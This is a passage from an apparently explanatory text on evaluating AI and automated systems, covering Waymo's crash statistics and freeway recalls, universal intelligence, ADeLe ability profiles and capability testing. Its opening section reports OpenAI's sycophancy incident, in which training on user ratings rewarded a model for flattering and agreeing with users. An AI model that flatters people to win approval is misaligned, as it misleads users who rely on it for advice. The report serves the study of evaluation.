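OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings carry information about quality, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

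The update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update because of the users' response.

The trial with users was a weak check on flattery, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and its higher ratings in the trial will look like an improvement. The model's purpose had also become harder to fulfil. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and an agreeable answer can do more harm there than in reply to a question about spreadsheets.

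OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for how much each change contributed, so the ratings may have been only a small part of the cause. It now says it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

The same risk would arise at the refund desk if the vendor trained the system on customers' ratings. The average rating could rise because service improved or because the system made more wrongful payments, and the owner would need her staff's audits to tell which had happened.

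## Restricting the conditions of use: the case of automated driving

The owner of the refund desk limited her claim of success to requests in English about domestic orders under £200. Companies that build driverless cars restrict their claims in the same way with an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they say a driving system works. The definition from SAE International, the engineering body whose terms the car industry uses, includes limits on place, weather and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's domain might cover the streets of central Phoenix in clear weather but exclude freeways.

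### Writing the domain down and staying inside it

Nobody could list every situation that a car able to drive anywhere would have to handle. A company that excludes snow doesn't have to show that its car can find lane markings covered by snow. But the domain doesn't limit the events that can occur under the permitted conditions. A child can still run out from behind a parked van on a permitted street on a dry afternoon. In Partridge and Wilks's terms, the company may be able to mark off the permitted conditions completely without being able to mark off acceptable driving completely.

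An international standard from 2023, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The list is useful only if the car or its operator can tell when a condition no longer holds. An invented robotaxi service might use these rules:

| Condition | Limit | How the car can tell | What it does |
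|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside a boundary on the map | Compares its position with the map | Never plans a route across the boundary |
| Road type | Streets with limits up to 45 mph | Looks up the road on the map | Takes other streets |
| Weather | No snow or thick fog | Measures how far its sensors can see | Stops in a safe place |
| Closures | No lanes closed for roadworks | Recognises cones, signs and barriers | Turns off before the closure |

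The car can check the location and road type before it sets off, but fog may come down during the trip. With no driver to take over, the car then has to reach a safe stop by itself. On a quiet street it can pull over to the kerb, but on a freeway with no hard shoulder, stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on slowly. Some cars can also ask a person for help. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote staff who give its cars information about unusual scenes.

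Closures are harder, because the car has to recognise them from its sensor data. If it fails to recognise the cones, it enters the closure without detecting that it has left its domain, so leaving the domain doesn't trigger a stop. Suppose a car meets a closure once every 1,000 freeway miles and recognises 99.9 per cent of them. It will enter about one closure per million miles, so a fleet that drives a million freeway miles a week will enter about one a week.

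The list of conditions can also be incomplete. Sometimes an entry is too coarse, as when a map shows a freeway as one kind of road whether it is open or full of workers. A designer might also overlook a condition entirely, for example by listing rain, fog and roadworks but forgetting the traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them in every lane.

Conditions can change by official order too. Under California's 2026 rules, officials can close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, and Automotive Fleet reports that cars already inside must leave. A street can therefore drop out of the domain within an hour. Companies also widen their domains. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area where Waymo may operate, which in northern California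 had covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. Each extension can add conditions that the earlier driving never included.

### Three kinds of evidence

Once a company has stated its domain, it needs evidence that the cars are safe there. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) compares three sources of this evidence that people often treat as interchangeable.

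Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California file disengagement reports. Under the rules that Lin and colleagues describe, each company reported its test miles and its disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles did not intend these figures for ranking companies, though journalists and investors could easily use them that way. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests the same car in city traffic at rush hour. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states.

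Federal crash reports cover crashes instead of interventions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. These reports help regulators find dangerous faults, but some are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. They also lack a measure of *exposure*, the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred. Suppose one fleet has 60 crashes and another has 15. If the first drove 30 million miles and the second 3 million, their rates are

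60 / 30 = 2 crashes per million miles

15 / 3 = 5 crashes per million miles

The fleet with four times as many crashes has the lower rate.

Studies that adjust for mileage make this calculation and compare the result with human driving. Lin and colleagues cite *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Waymo's cars were in 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85 per cent fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence for a comparison, but it still depends on whether the people and the cars drove in similar conditions.

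### An evaluation contract for one claim

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who makes such a comparison should first write an *evaluation contract*, which states the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. Its five items are the construct, the exposure, the domain, the way the data were captured, and governance, which covers who controls the data and the comparison. Lin and colleagues do not test whether the contract improves evaluations, but it is easy to apply to the best-known claim about driverless cars.

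Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (about 182 instead of 1,023). It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
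|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The construct is safety, and the indicator is involvement in a crash that hurt anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault. This is much closer to what people mean by safety than a count of disengagements, but it leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. It also can't show by itself whether the cars prevent deaths, because deaths are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare them separately.

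Waymo measures exposure as miles driven with no human driver. It has to count crashes the same way for its own vehicles and for human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles involved in crashes, so it counts vehicles in the human data too. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would wrongly cut the human rate by almost half.

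Waymo's cars drive some of their miles empty, between passengers or to their depots, with nobody inside to injure. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent, and Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

The domain matters because human crash rates vary greatly from place to place. On surface streets (roads other than freeways), drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). Waymo therefore compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the same counties and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage records for human drivers are annual averages. None of its cities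 gets much snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow.

The human figures also exclude freeways. Waymo writes that it has limited freeway mileage and concentrates on surface streets, but it does not say whether the 271.3 million miles exclude freeways. The claim is therefore about city streets in five warm areas.

Waymo's crash rate is similar in all five areas, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73 per cent. That is still large, but a company could raise its overall reduction just by driving more in cities where people crash more often.

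Differences in crash reporting could also distort the comparison. Waymo has to report any crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. The share of unreported crashes may also differ between cities. The serious-injury figures don't include this correction, so it can't explain their 95 per cent reduction.

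Governance is a weak point of the claim, because Waymo owns the cars, chose the comparison and published the result. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones and those in old cars. That is the right group for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average driving, but a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. It cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so old cars explain little of the difference.

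Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage and method so that others can check its work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. For this study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. They were 91 per cent less likely to rear-end another vehicle and 40 per cent less likely to be hit from behind. The study covered roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

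The institute's study supports Waymo's claim of a reduction more than it supports the size Waymo gives. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the institute found a reduction of only 35 per cent in that city, while Waymo gives 90 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report and Waymo counted only those with injuries. The institute also relied on Waymo for some of the mileage, so its study was not entirely independent of the company.

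Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another difficulty in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo replies that it needs to combine versions to have enough data, and that recent miles make up a growing share. But a fault introduced by last month's update would hardly affect a total collected over several years.

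### Construction closures on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them. In the spring of 2026, several of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company stopped freeway driving in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software. Until the update was ready, the cars took other roads, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that this could make trips longer. Freeway trips gradually resumed from late July.

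The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after the earlier restrictions and corrections.

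Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every city. Sataua reports that, according to the company, the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for places where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, attributes the freeway recall to 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo had no final fix. At the end of November, the cars were still not using freeways.

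Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts are puzzled because freeways were supposed to be the easiest roads for driverless cars. Part of the answer may be that driving through a freeway closure is very different from normal freeway driving. An open freeway has no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. In a closure, workers may be standing in the lane, and the car has to follow a row of cones instead of its map while travelling much faster than it would in town.

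### A good average and a newly found limit

The crash statistics are consistent with the closures. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and the closures were on freeways. The November entries came after the period the statistics cover, and since nobody was hurt, they would not have counted as injury crashes anyway.

Even if people had been hurt, the average would have hidden the problem. If all 11 entries had caused an injury crash during the period covered, Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 to 193, and the reduction would have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent. In general, if a share w of the miles takes place under an unusual condition,

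average rate = (1 − w) × usual rate + w × rate under that condition

If one mile in 10,000 is near a closure and crashes are 100 times as frequent there, the average crash rate rises by only 1 per cent. A fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still be a serious danger to road crews.

Waymo and the DMV also use different kinds of criteria. Waymo reports an average, while the DMV in effect set a minimum condition, like the shop owner's cap on wrongful payments. There is a good argument for a minimum condition here, because road workers gain little when a passenger's trip across town is safer.

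The ban may also lead some passengers to drive themselves on the freeway, and if Waymo's cars are safer there overall than human drivers, some of those passengers will be hurt as a result. Neither side can show whether they are safer, because Waymo hasn't yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and its record on city streets can't substitute for one. Reimer thinks companies should have to be far safer than human drivers before they expand, but that standard would also delay any benefit from cars that are only moderately safer.

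A car can obey a ban on all freeways by using its map, even if the ban seems crude when the trouble is confined to closures. A narrower rule, such as "freeways except where lanes are closed", would require the car to recognise closed lanes, which is the ability that failed. Waymo could use such a rule if it had another way to find closures, such as a reliable live list from the road authorities, although cones sometimes go up before anyone updates a list.

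The same test applies to the refund desk. The owner can exclude orders over £200 because the system can read the price, but she can't usefully exclude "requests that the system would misunderstand" because the system may not notice when it misunderstands one. If bundle discounts cause the errors, she could instead send every order with a discount code to staff, though they would then also get many requests that the system could have handled.

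The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. The number of closures that the cars approach is a better measure of exposure than miles driven, because miles on city streets would not help to show that the problem is fixed, and freeway miles might pass few roadworks. The count would be split by layout, by day or night, and by whether the closure is on the map. The pass mark would be a maximum share of closures that the cars enter, whether or not anyone is hurt.

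## Predicting success on new tasks from ability profiles

Every test described so far applies to a single application. If the owner of the refund desk wants the same system to answer questions about deliveries, she has to write new test requests and set a new pass mark. A measure of what the system can do in general might let her predict how well it would do instead. NIST's 2000 workshop left open whether intelligence could be measured independently of goals, and two researchers proposed such a measure a few years later.

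### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They treat every task as a series of steps in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar whenever it is right. With fair coins, its best strategy is to always guess one.

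They combine the results from all environments into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

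Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally. They gave simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

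Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. This is partly because no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated Υ by generating random programs in a tiny programming language, running an agent in the environment each one produced, and averaging the rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often, so their environments get more weight in the average. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for too long.

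The result also depends on the programming language. Environments made of lists have short programs in a language designed for handling lists, so they count for more, as do logic puzzles in a language built around logical rules. Legg and Veness note that there is no standard language and that the choice matters for agents of limited ability. A language that resembled the real world could give common challenges more weight, but it would be much harder to develop.

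The refund desk would be one complicated environment in this sum. If its shortest program were 10,000 bits long, its weight would be 2^(−10,000), so a system that got every refund wrong would lose almost nothing from its score.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to rule out general measures. David Wolpert proved a version of it for learning in 1996. Suppose there are n refund requests, and the correct decision on each is either to pay or to refuse. A learning method is given the correct decisions on some requests and predicts the rest. There are 2^n ways to assign correct decisions to the requests. Averaged over all of them with equal weight, every learning method gets exactly half of its predictions right.

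For any unseen request, the proof pairs each assignment with the one that differs only in the correct decision on that request. The method is given the same examples in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which is right in one case and wrong in the other. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for methods that search a finite set of options for the best one. Methods that never try an option twice all do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

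The theorem depends on giving every assignment equal weight. In most of the 2^n assignments, the decisions follow no pattern. For example, a customer who returns a lamp after ten or twelve days might deserve a refund while one who returns it after eleven does not, a policy no shop has. A method that looks for a time limit will get much more than half of the decisions right on the policies that shops actually have, and slightly less than half on average over the rest.

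General measures are therefore possible for the problems that occur in practice, as long as someone decides which problems those are and how much each counts. Universal intelligence weights problems by the length of the programs that describe them. A more practical approach is to describe real test questions by what they demand and see which demands a system can meet.

### Scoring demands and abilities on the same scales

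*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a method of this kind, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It gives each AI model a profile of 18 abilities instead of one number.

The method first uses 18 rubrics to score what each test question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing what one doesn't know, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, which can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Each rubric runs from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. Each level is meant to be about ten times as demanding as the one below. A group should need about 1,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them can answer a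 level 3 question.

A nineteenth number, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They reported in a 2025 preprint that its scores for a sample of questions closely matched the levels five people had agreed on.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand. For level 3 in natural science, for example, they used only questions that demand level 3 in natural science and no more than level 3 in anything else. Otherwise, a model that failed because of difficult arithmetic might appear to know little science. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

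The open model Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the selected questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered its average to below 40 per cent but left its ability score at 4.3. An ability score therefore depends much less than a benchmark score on how many hard questions a test contains. Differences in the number of hard questions help explain why, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another.

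An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can be trusted with questions at level 4, since it fails almost half of them. Suppose the chance of success follows the standard logistic curve:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

To succeed 97 per cent of the time, a model then needs an ability about 3.5 levels above the demand. The slopes of the real curves vary, so this margin varies too. Abilities above 5 are less certain because the test has few questions at the top level and the researchers assumed that success falls to zero by an imaginary level 20.

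For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. The forest uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. It learns directly from the model's results on other questions, so it doesn't use the ability profile.

### One request worked through

Suppose a customer buys five lamps in a bundle for £120 instead of £150, then returns three. She claims £72, three-fifths of what she paid. Under the shop's rules, anyone who keeps fewer than four items pays the full price of £30 for each, so she owes £60 for the two she kept and her refund is £60. The system has to decide whether to pay the £72.

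The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a simple formula that does use the ability profile. It applies the logistic curve to each of the 18 abilities, adds the chance of guessing correctly, and averages the 19 values. The demands and abilities here are invented:

| Ability | Demand | System's ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | 4 | 73% |
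| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Knowledge of applied sciences (includes business) | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Coping with unusual questions | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Each of the other 13 | 1 | 5 | 98% |
| Guessing between yes and no | – | – | 50% |

One version of the formula takes the geometric mean of the 19 values (the nineteenth root of their product), which gives about 86 per cent. If the owner wants 97 per cent of decisions to be right, she should have staff handle requests like this one.

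The calculation also shows a weakness of the formula. The request is more unusual than the system can usually cope with, but this has little effect on the result because it is only one of 19 values. If the system's ability to cope with unusual questions were 8 instead of 3, the result would rise only from 86 to 92 per cent. By contrast, the random forest can learn from past results how much a shortfall matters. If the system had answered only 60 of 100 questions with similar demands correctly, the forest would predict close to 60 per cent.

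### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues measured the discrimination and calibration of the predictions. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, which they measured with the AUROC, as in the sepsis studies. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match the results. If the predictor gives 80 per cent to each of 1,000 questions, the model should answer about 800 correctly. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of questions the model answers correctly.

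They compared the random forest with a small language model that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question. Both faced unseen questions from familiar tasks, then tasks left out of the training, and finally whole benchmarks left out of it. These figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| Questions from | AUROC, demand scores | AUROC, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, demand scores | Calibration error, fine-tuned model |
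|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 points | 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 points | 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand scores separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model's predictions, but their probabilities were more accurate. The predictions based on demand scores also worsened less on unfamiliar questions. The simple formula did worse than either method on familiar tasks. The version in the example had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 21 points.

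The owner's requests would differ from the predictor's training data at least as much as a new benchmark does, so the bottom row is the most relevant to her. The row gives averages, and the results differed between models. The AUROC was still 0.83 for GPT-4o, but fell to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15. The calibration error for o1 was only 1.5 points. The predictor could therefore estimate well how many questions o1 would get right, but was much less able to identify which ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models, and models have become stronger since.

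Some of the predictive power comes from features of the exam format. Using only unusualness, length and guessability, Zhou and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The other 16 scores alone achieved 0.83 and 0.73, so they carry most of the same information and more. But a predictor that relies on the number of answer options will be less useful for a refund desk, where customers' requests don't come with answer options. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, 5,631 of the questions, about 35 per cent, come from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

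### Why "88 per cent accuracy" can mislead

Microsoft, which took part in the research, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but does not explain how it arrived at this figure. In the preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks is also 0.88, so Microsoft may have reported that number as accuracy. If so, the figure measures how well the predictor ranks questions on familiar tasks, and the AUROC for new tasks is 0.85.

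Even a true accuracy of 88 per cent would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the model succeeds. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly and o1 answered 84 per cent, so a predictor that always forecast success would reach those accuracies. An accuracy of 88 per cent would improve on this by 17 percentage points for GPT-4o but by only 4 for o1.

Accuracy also ignores how confident each prediction is, which can decide what the owner should do. Suppose the system proposes to refuse one request and to pay another, and the predictor gives each decision a 90 per cent chance of being right. At the costs the owner estimated earlier for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, the expected costs of error are

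0.10 × £80 = £8

0.10 × £20 = £2

If it costs £4 to have staff handle a request, she should send them the first request and let the system pay the second. But if the refusal's true chance of being right were 96 per cent, its expected cost would be only £3.20, and she should leave the first request to the system too. A measure of accuracy treats both probabilities alike, because each counts as a prediction of success.

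### Matching profiles to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) applies the approach to workplaces, to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. The five researchers, three of them from the ADeLe team, profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 benchmark questions and asked employees what their work requires.

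The researchers began with 18 capabilities, different from those in ADeLe. Two language models scored what each question demands, but their scores differed so much for two of the capabilities that the researchers dropped them. One was prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Many of the remaining 16 tended to occur in the same questions, so the researchers merged them into eight.

On the human side, they used answers from 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper" and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The researchers then calculated a suitability score:

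log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here S is suitability, each w is a capability's share of the points, and each c is the system's level of that capability on a logarithmic scale. Suppose language has 60 per cent of an activity's points and planning has 40 per cent. A system with level 4 in language and level 2 in planning would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. The score is only for comparison and is not a probability of success.

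The six systems had similar profiles, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, practical reasoning about actions, and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order hardly changed because employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities, such as planning, language and memory, whatever the activity. The detailed profiles therefore added little to an overall ranking for choosing among these six systems. They were more useful for deciding which activities to try first. At one company, 35 employees' answers suggested that communication and research were the best opportunities, while problem solving was important but less suited to the systems.

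Prunty and colleagues did not check any of these scores against real work. They tested the profiling method on 20 simulated agents whose capabilities they had set. It recovered the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the researchers used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to interpret them, so the test cannot show that those assumptions hold for real systems. They present the scores as a guide to what is worth piloting, not a replacement for a pilot.

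They also point out that employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands. Refund staff might give half their points to language even though the letters need only plain English. A system with far more language ability than the job requires would then get a high score, which could hide poor planning. Employees may also describe how a person does the job when an AI system would do it another way. The study also tested each model by itself, while a company might give it tools, such as a calendar, that make up for a weak memory.

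### What a profile leaves out

An ability profile contains nothing about the owner's criteria. Her rule that letters must not apologise for things the shop did not do is easy to follow, so a rubric would give it a low demand score. A system with excellent language ability can still break the rule in every letter if nobody tells it the rule, or if its training has made it prone to apologising. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for such tendencies, which they call propensities, but the current 18 scales measure only abilities.

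The predictor also leaves out the costs of errors, since it gives a single probability of being correct and doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. The owner can add the costs herself, as in the calculation for the two requests, but this works only if the probabilities are accurate for her shop.

The workflow is harder to include in the prediction because it isn't a property of the model or of any single question. ADeLe predicts whether a model will correctly answer a complete written question, but a real customer may mention the missing lamp only in the fourth message, after the system has already offered a refund. The result also depends on whether the order record is up to date and whether staff have time for the requests passed to them.

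Some demands have no rubric. The shop's system may need to resist a customer who falsely claims that a manager promised something, or remember on Friday to check a parcel it asked about on Monday. Researchers can write a rubric only after somebody has noticed the demand, and even then the scores may be inconsistent, as they were on the prospective memory scale. A request with an unrecognised demand can be rated easy on all 18 scales and so get a high predicted probability of success.

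The owner can find out how much this matters by testing the predictor on her own requests. She would score the demands of a few hundred past requests, record the predicted probabilities of success, and have staff audit the system's decisions. If the predictor gave about a 90 per cent chance of success for 200 of the requests and staff found only 150 of those decisions correct, the true rate for that group would be close to 75 per cent. The predictor would then be missing something about her shop, which she could look for in the 50 wrong decisions.

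## Searching for a system's limits by testing

An ability profile can suggest where a system will start to fail, but the owner of the refund desk has to test whether it fails there. Suppose she gives the system ten requests in which a customer returns part of a discounted bundle, and it gets seven wrong. The system may be unable to handle such requests, or it may have failed only because of the way she set it up.

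### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well on an exam without competence by cheating, or can know the material but panic and fail.

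A single test result is weak evidence that a model has or lacks a capability. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under suitable conditions, so a lucky guess doesn't count. A single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording, unstable output or a program that misreads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation, not a diagnosis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires, though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it has the ability.

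Despite its name, the competence limit that the owner is looking for concerns how the system performs in her setup. If it fails bundle returns there, she should send them to staff, even if a better setup would let it handle them. A vendor who says that a model *cannot* do something makes a stronger claim, and needs evidence that it still fails after people have tried hard to help it succeed. This evidence matters most when safety depends on the model being unable to do the task. If the owner's system fails twice in testing to write a convincing fake receipt, she shouldn't assume that it can't, because a fraudster with a better prompt might get it to write one.

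### Prompts, tools and effort

Millière and Rathkopf describe several cases in which changing the test changed a system's apparent limit. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

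The limits a test finds can also depend on which tools the system has. Webb and colleagues had found that language models could complete analogies between strings of letters, such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the models' worse performance as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If that is right, the test found a limit in the models' ability to count rather than in their ability to reason by analogy.

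The amount of computation a model can use also changes the result. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal calculations an adjustable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more.

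Newer models would find these puzzles easy, but their results still depend on the setup. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the tools, settings and computing budget among the things an evaluation must describe. The owner should test the setup she means to use. If longer reasoning raises the success rate on bundle returns from 60 to 97 per cent but costs 40p a request instead of 5p, the system's limit depends partly on what she is willing to pay.

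### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system then handles 300 randomly chosen requests without a single failure. Its failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

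For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

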